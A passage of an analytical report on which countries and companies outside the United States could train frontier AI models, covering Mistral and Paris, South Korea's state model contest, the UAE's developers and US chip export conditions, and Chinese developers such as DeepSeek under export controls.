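Mistral used a cluster from the American cloud company CoreWeave for its first model, Mistral 7B, and had help from the operators of Leonardo, a public supercomputer in Italy. In 2025 it announced plans for its own data centre near Paris. Mistral says it trained Mistral Large 3, released that December, on 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips. SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five American developers in Epoch AI's estimates, had the equivalent of 620,000 H100s at the time. An H200 does about as much arithmetic as an H100,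 so Mistral's cluster was about 0.5% of the size. This somewhat overstates the gap, because SpaceXAI's figure also includes chips used for experiments and for serving users.

Model design does not look like Mistral's main constraint. Artificial Analysis lists Mistral Large 3 at 675 billion parameters, with 41 billion active per token, not far below the 49 billion active in the later DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

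Mistral Large 4 followed in October 2026. Artificial Analysis' *Mistral* gives it a score of 26 on version 5.0.1 of the Intelligence Index, compared with 5 for Mistral Medium 3.5. The preview had scored 25. Between preview and release, the company also cut the average time per task from about 40 minutes to 20 and the average cost from $4.21 to $2.06.

Mistral's score of 26 is a large improvement on those of its earlier models. It cannot be compared with the leaders' scores of 53 in September, which come from an earlier version of the index with different tests, so it does not show how many months Mistral is behind them.

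Mistral's small cluster and France's single notable model in 2025 suggest that Mistral is a follower. Artificial Analysis lists eleven models for Mistral, including GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, so Mistral apparently serves a competitor's model to its own customers. That may be a sensible way to sell computing, but a developer with the best models would have less reason to do it.

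### What the measures would have predicted

The measures disagree about whether Paris, or France as a whole, stands out:

| Measure | Highest in Europe | Position of Paris or France |
|---|---|---|
| Number of AI patents, 2003–2021 | Île-de-France, Upper Bavaria, Stockholm | Paris region in the top three |
| Integration of AI skills, 1990–2021 | Italy | France behind Italy, Finland, the Netherlands and Sweden |
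| Number of AI papers, 2015–2024 | Warsaw, Paris, Madrid | Paris second |
| AI share of research papers, 2015–2024 | Burgas, Olomouc, Giessen | Paris outside the top 20 |

Simple totals point to Paris, while measures that adjust for size do not, as one would expect if frontier training depends on scale. But totals also point to Munich, Stockholm, Warsaw and Madrid, none of which has a developer of Mistral's standing. Île-de-France is also the most populous region of its kind in the EU, so population alone would have predicted it too. One success is too few to tell whether patents improve on that prediction.

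### A few experienced people or a deep regional base

Choose Paris Region, the area's promotion agency, presents Mistral as a product of the local talent pool. It counts 710,000 people in AI and digital industries and says the region has the largest ICT workforce in Europe. The agency's job is to attract companies, so its account is unlikely to be neutral, but it is consistent with Xiao and Boschma's finding that a strong ICT base favours AI invention.

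The founders' experience explains much better than a large workforce why Mistral appeared in 2023 and why it could release a competitive small model within months. They had already seen large training runs succeed and fail, and they left their employers just as ChatGPT had made investors eager to fund such people. In research on European companies, Igna and Venturini similarly found that the lead of the top AI innovators grew mainly because they accumulated skills internally. If know-how builds up inside companies, a region gets it when people leave those companies and stay nearby.

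Still, local schools help explain why the founders were in Paris. Mensch and Lample had studied at the École polytechnique outside the city. Meta opened its Paris laboratory in 2015 and DeepMind followed in 2018, probably in large part to hire mathematicians and engineers from schools like this one. The local supply of graduates therefore mattered mainly because it attracted employers who could pay for large training runs. A region with equally good graduates and no such employer would look just as promising in most of the data, but it would lack people with experience of large training runs, which is the scarcest kind.

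Dibiaggio and colleagues report a similar pattern for countries. International collaboration is associated with better integration of a country's AI skills, but also with fewer AI patents afterwards. They suggest that countries may do best by learning from foreign partners first and relying more on domestic ones later. Mistral fits this description, although the statistics cover joint patents, not researchers who change employers.

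If experienced people are the scarce input, the most useful regional indicator would be the number of residents who have worked on a large training run. Nobody publishes this number, and patents are a poor substitute. The number could also change quickly. If a dozen senior engineers moved from Paris to California, the region's ability to train a frontier model might fall sharply without any change in its patent record.

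### Too little money or scattered know-how

One explanation for Europe's position is that it lacks capital and compute. Dibiaggio and colleagues cite an estimate that private investment in ICT in the euro area trailed American investment by about €150 billion in 2000 and by €600 billion in 2019. Public investment is far too small to fill the gap. According to Evgenidis and colleagues, the European Commission invests over €1 billion a year in AI and hopes private investors and member states will help raise the total to €20 billion a year by the end of the decade. A year of investment at that level would cover roughly half a year of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at its rate in the third quarter of 2026.

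The other explanation is that Europe has the know-how but has not brought it together. Dibiaggio and colleagues find that the EU has no clear specialisation in AI because its member states do not divide the work among themselves. EU researchers presented about as many papers at the main AI conferences as American researchers did, so Europe does not obviously lack ideas. On this view, more money would mostly raise the salaries of people who remain in separate companies and countries.

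The evidence for scattered know-how is weaker than it first appears. Almost a third of AI patents are concentrated in three regions, although each is in a different country. South Korea's developers also did well despite their country's low integration. Mistral also fits this explanation poorly, because it brought experienced people together and still trained on a small fraction of the chips its American rivals had.

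Scattered know-how may better explain why Europe has only one Mistral, while a lack of capital and compute may better explain why Mistral is not at the frontier. The kind of spending also matters. Evgenidis and colleagues estimate that 10% more public research spending in a region leads to 2.7% more AI patents per person. They separated this effect from governments' tendency to fund regions that are already strong by using changes in national defence research budgets, which should not depend on a region's prospects in AI. The estimate is encouraging for a government that wants more AI invention in many places, but it describes gradual increases spread over many regions, and a frontier developer needs billions in one organisation within a few years.

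### How many European regions

Patent data support a list of nearly thirty European regions for AI invention in general, but the evidence supports only one or two for frontier development. Île-de-France has Mistral, a European-owned company that has trained several generations of large models and could move closer to the frontier with more compute. London has the headquarters of Google DeepMind and probably more people with frontier experience than any other European city, but an American parent company controls DeepMind's funding and chips. Inspectors who need to talk to the engineers would have to visit both Paris and London. Negotiators looking for a European owner who could decide to train a frontier model would find one only in Paris, and that company is so far only a potential frontier developer.

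## South Korea and the United Arab Emirates: two state-backed attempts

Private investors paid for Mistral, and American companies had trained its founders. The governments of South Korea and the United Arab Emirates are each trying to create a leading developer. South Korea has a broad base of advanced exporters, including Samsung and SK Hynix, two of the world's three biggest makers of memory chips. The Emirates have capital, cheap energy and access to imported chips, but a narrower industrial base.

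South Korea came fourth in the Growth Lab's 2024 complexity ranking, while the Emirates were outside the top five. AI patent totals for 2010 to 2023 work out to about 740 per million people in South Korea, 290 in Japan, 240 in the United States, 160 in China and 3 in the Emirates.

### South Korea's elimination contest

The South Korean government launched a contest in June 2025 to develop the country's best home-grown AI model. According to *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint* (Nam, 2026), the goal was to reach at least 95% of the performance of the leading global models. The government chose five teams, led by LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage, Naver Cloud and NC AI. It supplies them with chips, drops the weakest after each round, and plans to name two finalists in February 2027. In the first two rounds, benchmarks counted for 40 points, expert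 assessments for 35 and user evaluations for 25.

Teams have to train their models from scratch, and the ministry eliminated Naver Cloud in January 2026 for breaking this rule. The Korea Herald's *LG, SKT, Upstage advance in Korea’s sovereign AI project* reports that Naver had fine-tuned overseas models. KBS World's *Chính phủ Hàn Quốc công bố ba nhóm tiếp tục phát triển* reports that Naver used part of a model from Alibaba, although it passed the technical assessment. Naver's elimination is poor evidence that it could not train a model from scratch, since a company may borrow a component simply to save time. The ministry also dropped NC AI, for weaker performance.

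Naver, NC AI and Kakao declined to compete for the vacant place, and a start-up, Motif Technologies, took it. Before the next elimination in August, Artificial Analysis tested all four teams' models on version 4.1.1 of its Intelligence Index. The table also includes three other models scored on the same version.

| Developer | Model | Score | Result of the August round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K3 | 60 | – |
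| Motif Technologies | Motif 3 | 47 | Eliminated |
| Upstage | Solar Open 2 | 37 | Advanced |
| SK Telecom | A.X K2 | 35 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE 2.0 | 31 | Advanced |
| LG AI Research | K-EXAONE (first version) | 22 | – |
| Mohamed bin Zayed University (Emirates) | K2-V2 | 14 | – |

The four contest scores come from Kim (2026), *Motif 47 points, Upstage 37 points, SK 35 points, LG Corp. 31*, and the other scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* and *K-EXAONE vs K2-V2*. Motif 3 ranked tenth in the world and fourth among open-weight models, but its score was only 78% of Kimi K3's, and the score of LG's new model was 52%. If the 95% target refers to scores like these, all four teams missed it by a wide margin.

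The ministry eliminated Motif, the team with the highest index score, because of how it weighted the results. The index counted for 25 of the 100 points, so if the ministry converted scores proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG was worth only 4 points. The gap between the best and worst teams in the user evaluation was 5 points. The ministry found Motif's technology outstanding but its model less usable and less widely applicable than the others (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut in national AI model project*). These criteria are reasonable for choosing a model for Korean companies and public offices, but they are worse for finding the team most likely to reach the frontier, because a small start-up has had little chance to build a customer base like SK Telecom's.

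### From 1,000 chips to 10,000

The ministry supplied about 768 chips in the first half of 2026 and about 1,000 Nvidia B200s in the second, apparently to each team. A B200 can perform about 2.25 × 10^15 operations a second at the precision common in training. If 1,000 of them ran for six months (about 1.6 × 10^7 seconds) at 35% of that speed, the total would be:

1,000 × (2.25 × 10^15) × 0.35 × (1.6 × 10^7) ≈ 1.3 × 10^25 FLOP

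That is slightly more than DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro, but about an eighth of the 10^26 FLOP that the largest training runs probably passed in 2025. A team could train even at that smaller scale only by giving up all its experiments. The contest therefore gave each team enough compute to become a good follower, but not to match the leaders.

The government has come to a similar conclusion. In October 2026 it announced a separate frontier project, to begin in 2027, with 4.7 trillion won (about $3.5 billion) of public investment. *Korea to launch $3.5 bil. frontier AI project next year* (Nam, 2026) reports that 3.9 trillion won would go to 10,000 of Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin chips and 800 billion won to training data. Participating companies must match the public money. The state would hold equity instead of giving grants, possibly through a new company that brings several developers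 together. When officials asked the contest's teams whether giving each of them more chips would be enough, the teams answered that competing at the frontier would require pooling resources.

Park Jeong-ha, an opposition lawmaker, objected that the plan would use about 5 trillion won of public money and 11 trillion won of private money to create a company with exclusive privileges. Choi Kyoung-jin of Gachon University said in Lee (2026), *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*, that the original contest was also meant to produce a frontier model, and that "today's frontier and next year's frontier are different". The government has not settled the project's structure, but parliament passed a 2027 budget in December that includes 4.6 trillion won for chips, data and talent, according to Yonhap's *Science Ministry sets 2027 budget at $22.5B with focus on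 AI transformation*.

### Models from Abu Dhabi

The United Arab Emirates has two state-backed institutions that train models from scratch. The Technology Innovation Institute, a government research centre in Abu Dhabi, released Falcon 180B in 2023. The model has 180 billion parameters and was trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP of training compute. Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence trained K2-V2 and the K2-Horizon family.

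The largest K2-Horizon model took about half as much compute to pre-train as Falcon 180B did three years earlier. Over roughly the same period, the world's largest training runs at least doubled in size. Better data and designs probably make the newer model much more capable than Falcon, but the Emirates' developers have not kept up with the growth in scale.

The university has also adapted foreign models. In 2025 it released K2 Think with G42, the country's main AI company, and built it on Alibaba's open-weight Qwen2.5. K2 Think would have been ineligible for South Korea's contest. K2-Horizon's logs are much better evidence of know-how, because they record the university's team diagnosing failures in its own training run.

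### American chips and their conditions

G42 has much larger ambitions for data centres than for models. Its flagship project is Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt site in Abu Dhabi that G42 is building and that OpenAI and Oracle are to operate. Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank are also partners. One gigawatt is about half the power that all of OpenAI's computing drew at the end of 2025.

The United States controls exports of the chips. American companies used to need a licence to export them to the Emirates, and getting one could take months. A US rule of July 2026 dropped this requirement for G42, its cloud division Core42 and eight American companies, including Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, Amazon and xAI. Hindustan Times' *U.A.E. Rewarded With Coveted AI Chips for Supporting U.S. War in Iran* describes the rule as a reward for the Emirates' help in the war, including the dozens of airstrikes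 they carried out on Iran.

G42 and Core42 lose this status on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or the Commerce Department renews its approval. The rule doesn't define "US company". EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export-control experts had never seen such a clause and did not know whether incorporating in an American state would be enough or whether G42 would have to sell a majority stake. Emirati officials have reportedly indicated that G42 plans to become mostly American-owned. June Park, a political economist at Singapore Management University, instead expects Abu Dhabi to try to keep the current status without restructuring.

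If American investors bought control of G42, the Emirati government could no longer direct the company to train a frontier model, though its engineers and buildings could stay in Abu Dhabi. Negotiators would then have one fewer independent owner to persuade, but the engineers would still have the same skills.

### What a host learns

Hosting a data centre gives a country useful experience in supplying power, cooling buildings and connecting machines, but these are only a small part of training a model. The tenant's staff, who can work from another continent, choose the data, adjust the training settings and decide how far back to restart when a run fails. If OpenAI trained its next model in Abu Dhabi, hosting the run would not give the Emirates a frontier developer.

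Having the chips on its territory still gives the host government some power. It could cut off the electricity or seize the machines, though it would then probably lose access to new chips and to the tenant's software. The location also exposes the machines to attack. Attacks in March 2026 damaged two of Amazon's data-centre zones in the Emirates, and in September Amazon said it could not restore data that customers had kept in only one of its zones there, according to EnterpriseAM's *A chip deadline and a war will test how much of its AI buildout the Gulf controls* (2026).

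Core42 also operates chips in the United States, where it is expanding a site in New York from 18 to 60 megawatts. Counting chips by location would attribute these to the United States and OpenAI's chips in Abu Dhabi to the Emirates, which would be misleading about who can train a frontier model.

Financial stakes are even weaker evidence of know-how. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, has backed OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, but no Gulf investor holds as much as 5% of Anthropic. MGX may earn a good return on such a stake without anyone in Abu Dhabi learning how to train a model.

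### Which shortage matters most

South Korea's most pressing shortage is compute concentrated in one place. At least four teams have shown they can train competitive models from scratch, and Motif came within 13 points of a leading Chinese model. Ryu Je-myung, the vice minister responsible for the programme, said a country cannot keep up with frontier models by giving companies 1,000 chips each (안, 2026, *류제명 2차관 "독파모 계속될 것⋯프론티어AI도 새롭게 추진"*).

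With more chips, developers would soon run into other shortages. *프런티어 AI 경위 따지자…배경훈 "대통령 지시사항이 아니다"* (이, 2026) reports that science minister Bae Kyung-hoon told parliament that the contest had been short of people and data as well as resources, and that resources alone do not produce a model like Anthropic's Claude Mythos. Upstage planned to recruit AI scholars from Stanford and New York University. The data budget would buy about 1 trillion high-quality tokens, while DeepSeek-V4's training data contains about 32 trillion, so the purchased data can only supplement the text that developers collect themselves. Good Korean text is especially scarce. Existing collections often rely on translations, according to the head of a joint laboratory of Nvidia and the Korean university KAIST.

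Domestic developers could also struggle to find customers. Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University expects companies and public bodies to prefer a frontier model over the contest's winners if South Korea builds one. By the same reasoning, if Korean companies can buy a better model from abroad, a domestic developer may have to rely on public money or on customers who need a Korean supplier for security reasons.

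The models published so far in the Emirates needed few chips, even though a foreign government's control over the supply makes chips look like the obvious constraint. The K2 Team trained on Nvidia H200 chips, and 1,000 of them running at the same 35% of peak speed could have done the arithmetic for the largest K2-Horizon model in a little over two months. At OpenAI's ratio of power to chips, the 18 megawatts at Core42's New York site would support the equivalent of about 16,000 H100s. Many of those chips are presumably serving customers, but G42 could probably have supported a much larger training run if it had made this a priority.

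A shortage of experienced staff therefore probably limits the Emirates more than a shortage of chips today, though the evidence is indirect. The K2 Team has dealt with failures in training runs of about 10^24 FLOP, but a run 50 times larger would cause failures that the team may never have seen. Chips would become the main limit if the team grew enough to attempt such a run, or if the United States let G42's status expire.

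### Did the ECI predict the difference?

The ECI ranks South Korea above the United Arab Emirates, which matches their results in AI. South Korea has more developers, and even LG's first K-EXAONE outscored the UAE's K2-V2. But two countries are a weak test of the index. South Korea also has about five times as many people, and a simple count of patents or engineers would have put the two in the same order.

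The ECI is a worse guide to other countries. Japan, Switzerland and Taiwan rank above South Korea, yet Motif 3 was the best model from any country outside the United States and China in August 2026. South Korea's export strength is also less directly connected to its models than it might seem. The country makes memory but has to buy the processors for training from Nvidia, and the two highest scores in the contest came from start-ups, not from the industrial groups behind most of its exports.

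The ECI would be most misleading about the Emirates if it led a regulator to ignore the country. Oil dominates the country's export record, which barely reflects the researchers who moved to Abu Dhabi to work at a well-funded university. The government hired a team and paid for chips, and within a few years it had models trained from scratch. The capability model predicts this result when a place can buy or hire much of what it lacks.

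### Could either reach the frontier?

South Korea has the better case. On the same version of the index, LG's score rose from 22 to 31 between its two models, and Motif had the fourth-best open-weight model in the world. Ten times as many chips would allow a run of more than 10^26 FLOP in six months, even if each Vera Rubin chip were no faster than a B200. The government could also put the best engineers from several teams into one organisation, which Europe has not done. Bae, who has an interest in the matter as the minister asking for the money, considers South Korea the only country besides the United States and China that can develop frontier AI.

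South Korea will probably remain a follower through 2027, although a pooled team could shorten its lag considerably. The government's own target is to come close to China's best open models, and Ryu calls it unrealistic to compete on equal terms with American companies. If the largest training runs grow by Epoch AI's median factor of 4.6 a year from 10^26 FLOP in 2025, they will reach about 2 × 10^27 in 2027, or 20 times the cautious estimate for South Korea. Faster chips and private money would narrow this gap but probably not close it. The public investment of $3.5 billion equals about a month of Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

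The Emirates could move faster if their leaders chose to. They have pledged to invest $1.4 trillion in the United States, and a small fraction of that would pay for a frontier training run. Unlike South Korea, they could use a gigawatt-scale site in their own country if they reserved part of it for their own models. But their sovereign funds have so far invested in American developers and hosted their chips instead of competing with them. To compete, the Emirates would also need the US government to keep licensing chips to them, which it might be reluctant to do for a rival to American companies.

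## Chinese developers under chip export controls

The United States banned sales of the best AI chips to China in October 2022. Since then, Chinese developers have mostly worked without the US approval that the United Arab Emirates relies on to buy American chips. They still have engineers, electricity, investors and a large home market, so China is the best available test of how restricting a single input affects the number of capable developers.

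### What the controls restrict

The United States tightened the controls in steps, and each step left a gap. According to Rhodium Group's early 2025 analysis, *Silent Saboteurs*, the first round covered Nvidia's H100. Nvidia then sold China the H800, which has slower connections between chips, until a second round banned it in October 2023. In December 2024 the United States also restricted exports of high-bandwidth memory, which Huawei needs for its Ascend chips. The press had reported the plan six months earlier, which gave Huawei time to stockpile the memory.

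Nvidia's next chip for China was the H20. Nvidia sold more than a million of them in 2024, while Huawei sold 200,000 AI chips, according to *China’s drive toward self-reliance in artificial intelligence*, a study by the German research institute MERICS. The United States imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, but in December 2025 President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell the much faster H200 to approved Chinese customers.

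The controls also cover the machines that make chips. SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, lacks the newest lithography equipment, so it has to expose each layer several times on older machines, which ruins more chips. MERICS reports that Huawei has access to up to 70% of SMIC's most advanced capacity, so China's other chip designers compete for the rest.

### DeepSeek's team and its first cluster

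DeepSeek started in 2023 with money from High-Flyer, Liang Wenfeng's hedge fund. High-Flyer had bought about 10,000 Nvidia A100 chips before the first export controls, and its engineers had built them into a cluster called Fire-Flyer 2. DeepSeek therefore began with a large stock of chips and people experienced in running them, which most start-ups lack.

Researchers at the Hoover Institution, an American think tank, found in 2025 that more than half of the researchers who wrote DeepSeek's papers had never studied or worked abroad. Mistral's founders, by contrast, learned to train large models at American companies. Chinese developers also benefit from the wider labour market. Fortune (2026) reports that Chinese AI engineers earn about $57,000 a year on average and that China trains one and a half to two times as many PhDs in relevant fields as the United States.

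### How V3 and R1 saved compute

DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024. It is a mixture of experts with 671 billion parameters, of which only 37 billion are active for each token, and it trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which uses all its parameters for every token, took about eleven times as much compute to train as DeepSeek-V3, but V3 beat it on most of the tests that DeepSeek reported.

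DeepSeek also saved chip time by doing most of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers instead of the usual 16-bit ones. This lets a chip do up to twice as many operations per second but can introduce rounding errors that ruin a training run. The engineers limited these errors by scaling small blocks of numbers separately. They also reduced delays from the H800's slow connections by reserving 20 of each chip's 132 processing units for communication and scheduling the work so that data moved while the other units calculated.

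R1, released in January 2025, is V3 with further training in step-by-step reasoning. A common method of reinforcement learning needs a second large model to estimate how good each answer is. DeepSeek dropped this model and had R1 answer each question several times, then compared the answers with one another:

advantage of an answer = (its reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

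If two of four answers to a maths problem are correct, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. Their average and standard deviation are both 0.5, so the correct answers get an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1, and training makes the correct ones more likely. If all four are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. The method therefore needs problems that are neither too easy nor too hard.

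### What $5.6 million paid for

DeepSeek's report on V3 gave a training cost of $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million hours of H800 time at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. This covers pre-training, an extension to longer texts and a short post-training phase. Many readers took it as the cost of building a frontier model, but it excludes salaries, data, the purchase of the chips and, as the report states, earlier research and experiments. The $294,000 that DeepSeek later published for R1 covers even less, because it excludes the cost of V3.

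The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek and High-Flyer had spent more than $500 million on AI chips. A team that already had V3's design, data and staff could have repeated its training run for a few million dollars, but a newcomer would also have had to pay for most of the investment that preceded it.

The published figure is plausible because it implies a level of chip utilization that good teams routinely reach. Pre-training took 2.664 million chip-hours, so each chip must have averaged about 3.4 × 10^14 operations a second, or 35% of its peak speed with 16-bit numbers.

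### The disputes over smuggled chips and copied answers

DeepSeek could have trained V3 on the 2,048 H800s it reported, so accusations of smuggling concern the rest of its chips. SemiAnalysis estimated that the company had about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including H20s that were legal at the time. In June 2025 an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had obtained large volumes of H100s despite the ban and had tried to use shell companies in South-East Asia. Nvidia replied that its own review indicated that DeepSeek had used lawfully acquired H800s. In December 2025 *The Information* reported that DeepSeek was using smuggled chips of the newer Blackwell generation. Nvidia said that it had seen no evidence of this and that such a scheme seemed far-fetched.

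Neither side has published proof. Nvidia has a commercial interest in looser controls, and officials who favour stricter controls have an interest in showing that DeepSeek's success depended on breaking the existing ones. If the accusations are true, DeepSeek used more compute and was less efficient than its papers suggest.

The other dispute is about distillation. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had seen signs of DeepSeek training on its models' answers, which OpenAI's terms forbid. In the peer review of its R1 paper in *Nature*, DeepSeek denied training R1 on reasoning examples from OpenAI, but acknowledged that the web pages used to train V3 contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. In February 2026 Anthropic accused three companies of using fraudulent accounts to collect Claude's answers. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million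 by MiniMax.

DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges would add very little to pre-training. Even at 10,000 tokens each, they come to 1.5 billion tokens, less than 1/20,000 of V4-Pro's pre-training text. But post-training uses far less text. *SLAI T-Rex* used fewer than 1.5 billion tokens for its entire fine-tuning run, so a good set of exchanges this size could noticeably improve a model's coding or tool use, though it could not replace pre-training. The accusation against MiniMax is more serious because it involves almost ninety times as many exchanges.

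Some distillation is also ordinary engineering. *DeepSeek-V4* describes training separate specialist models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then teaching a single model to imitate them all. When two models give similar answers, an outsider cannot easily tell whether one learned from the other, both learned from the same web pages, or both teams used similar methods.

### V4, V4.1 and the move to Huawei

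DeepSeek released V4-Pro in April 2026, sixteen months after V3, using about three times V3's pre-training compute. At Epoch AI's median growth rate for the largest training runs, compute would have grown more than sevenfold in that time. DeepSeek may have chosen a smaller run, but we would expect this slower growth if it could not get enough chips.

Much of V4's design again saves compute. On a text of a million tokens, V4-Pro needs 27% of the operations per token and 10% of the memory for intermediate results that V3.2 needed. It saves both by compressing what it stores about earlier text and looking up only the most relevant parts. The developers admit that the design is relatively complex because they kept many tested components to limit risk.

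DeepSeek released a smaller model, V4.1-Flash, in September and an update in October. In DeepSeek's own tests, the update scored 77 on a software benchmark, compared with 74 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, according to Global Times' *DeepSeek unveils faster, cheaper AI model, with improved performance*. Output cost $0.59 to $1.19 per million tokens, compared with $25 for Opus 5. Folha de Pernambuco's *DeepSeek atualiza modelo de IA e intensifica disputa com concorrentes dos EUA* reported that DeepSeek's service failed for about five hours the same week. Some experts blamed a lack of compute. The shortage is partly DeepSeek's choice, since it reportedly spends more than 70% of its compute on training.

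DeepSeek's long-term response to the export controls is to move to Huawei's chips. In 2025, as MERICS reported, DeepSeek had judged Huawei's best chip inadequate for training, and users complained of frequent crashes and immature software. In September 2026, DeepSeek released versions of its main programming tools for Huawei's Ascend chips. In *The Huawei-DeepSeek Symbiosis*, Shan and Patel (2026) describe an exchange in which Huawei supplies compute, which DeepSeek cannot buy enough of, and DeepSeek serves as the frontier lab that Huawei lacks to prove its chips. They expect DeepSeek to run mainly on Huawei's technology by 2028 or even 2027.

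In December DeepSeek published the code it uses to serve V4.1-Flash on Huawei's Ascend chips, as TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (2026) reported. Other teams can now skip much of the work of adapting their models to Ascend. DeepSeek says each chip earns about $17.60 an hour at off-peak prices, a figure repeated in Global Times' *Domestic computing shares rise as DeepSeek open-sources inference code*. The figure is the company's own and Global Times is a state newspaper, but it would be hard for DeepSeek to fake serving real users at large scale.

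Serving a model is easier than pre-training one, however, because a failed chip interrupts a few conversations rather than a training run across thousands of machines. The evidence on pre-training is thinner. The delivery company Meituan claims to have trained a 1.6-trillion-parameter model entirely on Chinese chips, according to Fortune (2026). *The Information* reported in September that DeepSeek was training a 2-trillion-parameter model and would rely on Chinese chips for future training. 凤凰网's *DeepSeek V4.1 Pro或为2万亿参数* (2026) relayed that report but did not specify which chips were used for which tasks. Epoch AI studied more than 1,600 job postings at six Chinese developers in June 2026 and found that the developers still relied on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives.

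### The other developers and their money

DeepSeek is one of at least seven Chinese companies that train large general-purpose models from scratch. Alibaba, ByteDance and the phone maker Xiaomi can pay for this from other businesses. Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax are start-ups. Epoch AI found in October 2026 that six of the seven, all except Xiaomi, earned about 10% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined AI revenue. 张, in *国内“AI六小龙”营收合计仅为OpenAI+Anthropic的10%？*, gives the estimates for each company:

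| Developer | Annualised AI revenue, September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | $65 billion |
| OpenAI | $40 billion |
| ByteDance | $4 billion |
| Alibaba | $2.4 billion |
| Z.ai | $1.8 billion |
| Moonshot | $1 billion |
| DeepSeek | $1 billion |
| MiniMax | $0.8 billion |

The figures for ByteDance and Alibaba mainly cover selling access to models, so they leave out what AI adds to advertising and other products. DeepSeek's figure is uncertain, and Rhodium Group puts it at only $500 million, according to China Money Network's *Chinese AI Models Lag Behind U.S. Rivals in Revenue* (2026).

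Open weights help explain the low revenue. Z.ai put GLM-5.3-Flash on OpenRouter, a marketplace for access to models, and released its weights the same day. A day later, 12 other companies were selling the model, and after three weeks 26 were, some at lower prices. Z.ai's share of the model's OpenRouter traffic fell from 88% to 22% in 20 days. By the same account, only about 8% of what customers spend on DeepSeek's models reaches DeepSeek.

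Investors have so far covered the difference. The start-ups DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai and MiniMax raised about 9 billion yuan in 2025 and 179 billion (about $27 billion) in the first eight months of 2026, according to 凤凰网's *中国七大AI厂商ARR达107亿美元，但仅约为OpenAI和Anthropic的十分之一* (2026), which summarises Rhodium Group's research. Anthropic alone would spend $27 billion on compute and infrastructure in about eight months at its third-quarter rate. Rhodium also puts Chinese spending on AI infrastructure in 2026 at $139 billion, compared with about $800 billion for American data centres.

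A shortage of money is hard to separate from a shortage of chips. A company with little revenue cannot order a million chips, but the controls also reduce revenue, because a developer short of chips has to turn customers away. Large companies can get around part of the problem by training abroad. The *Financial Times* reported in November 2025 that Alibaba and ByteDance were training models in South-East Asian data centres, where they could legally rent Nvidia chips. A start-up with less money and fewer foreign subsidiaries would find this harder, so the controls may favour the largest companies.

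The field had already begun to narrow. Osawa's *DeepSeek’s Success Contrasts With China AI Startups’ Struggles* lists the "six little dragons" that led China's start-ups before DeepSeek: MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai (then called Zhipu), StepFun, Baichuan and 01.AI. Only the first three are among the six companies Epoch AI identifies as leading, though StepFun still trains large models. In June 2026, a JPMorgan analyst described a shift from a "hundred-model" contest to a small group of leaders (South China Morning Post, *China’s AI ‘hundred model’ war shifts to enterprise value, JPMorgan says*). High costs and price competition would probably have reduced the number of developers even without export controls.

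### Seven sources of know-how or one pool

Chinese developers learn a lot from one another. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from a commission that advises the US Congress, notes that most of China's leading labs publish details of their models. *DeepSeek-V4* describes a model that draws on ideas from several other developers. Its main training algorithm, Muon, came from the American researcher Keller Jordan, and Moonshot worked out how to use it on large models. Moonshot had earlier based its Kimi K2 on the design of DeepSeek-V3. Another part of V4, which widens the path that information takes between layers, started as a ByteDance idea called hyper-connections. The paper cites OpenAI for one of V4's two fixes for unstable training, which caps extreme values.

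Knowledge also spreads when researchers change employers. Luo Fuli, who co-wrote the V3 report, now leads Xiaomi's model team. ByteDance hired Wu Yonghui, a senior researcher, from Google in 2025. Such moves matter most for know-how that papers leave out, and they help explain how Xiaomi, a phone maker, became a serious developer so quickly.

Using a published method at scale takes more than reading the paper. When DeepSeek stacked many layers with ByteDance's hyper-connections, training often became unstable. Its researchers solved this by restricting how the layers could mix information, so that a signal could not grow as it passed through them. They then rewrote low-level code until the modified hyper-connections added only 6.7% to the time of a training step. A company with only the original paper would have had to work out how to stabilize training itself.

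The seven companies therefore share most of their published methods but have separate experience of making them work. Inspections would have to cover all seven, since any of them could train a large model if another closed. However, forecasts should not treat them as seven independent attempts to catch up with the leaders. If each had a 10% chance of catching up within a year, and those chances were independent, the probability that at least one succeeded would be 1 − 0.9^7, or 52%. If all seven depended on the same published breakthrough, the probability would be closer to 10%.

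The pool of published work also extends beyond China. Baichuan and 01.AI built early models on the architecture of Meta's Llama, and a team in Abu Dhabi borrowed model dimensions from Alibaba. The pool could shrink if developers published less. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 already requires companies that sell access to models and earn more than $20 million a year to sign a separate agreement. This requirement restricts sales and still lets other developers learn from the model, but a developer that needs more revenue has a reason to keep its next weights or methods private.

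### How far behind the open models are

Most measurements of the Chinese lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, the lag has been four months since January 2026, up slightly from an average of about three months between 2023 and 2025. Open-weight models are an imperfect proxy for Chinese models because some early open-weight leaders were American and companies such as ByteDance keep some of their best models closed.

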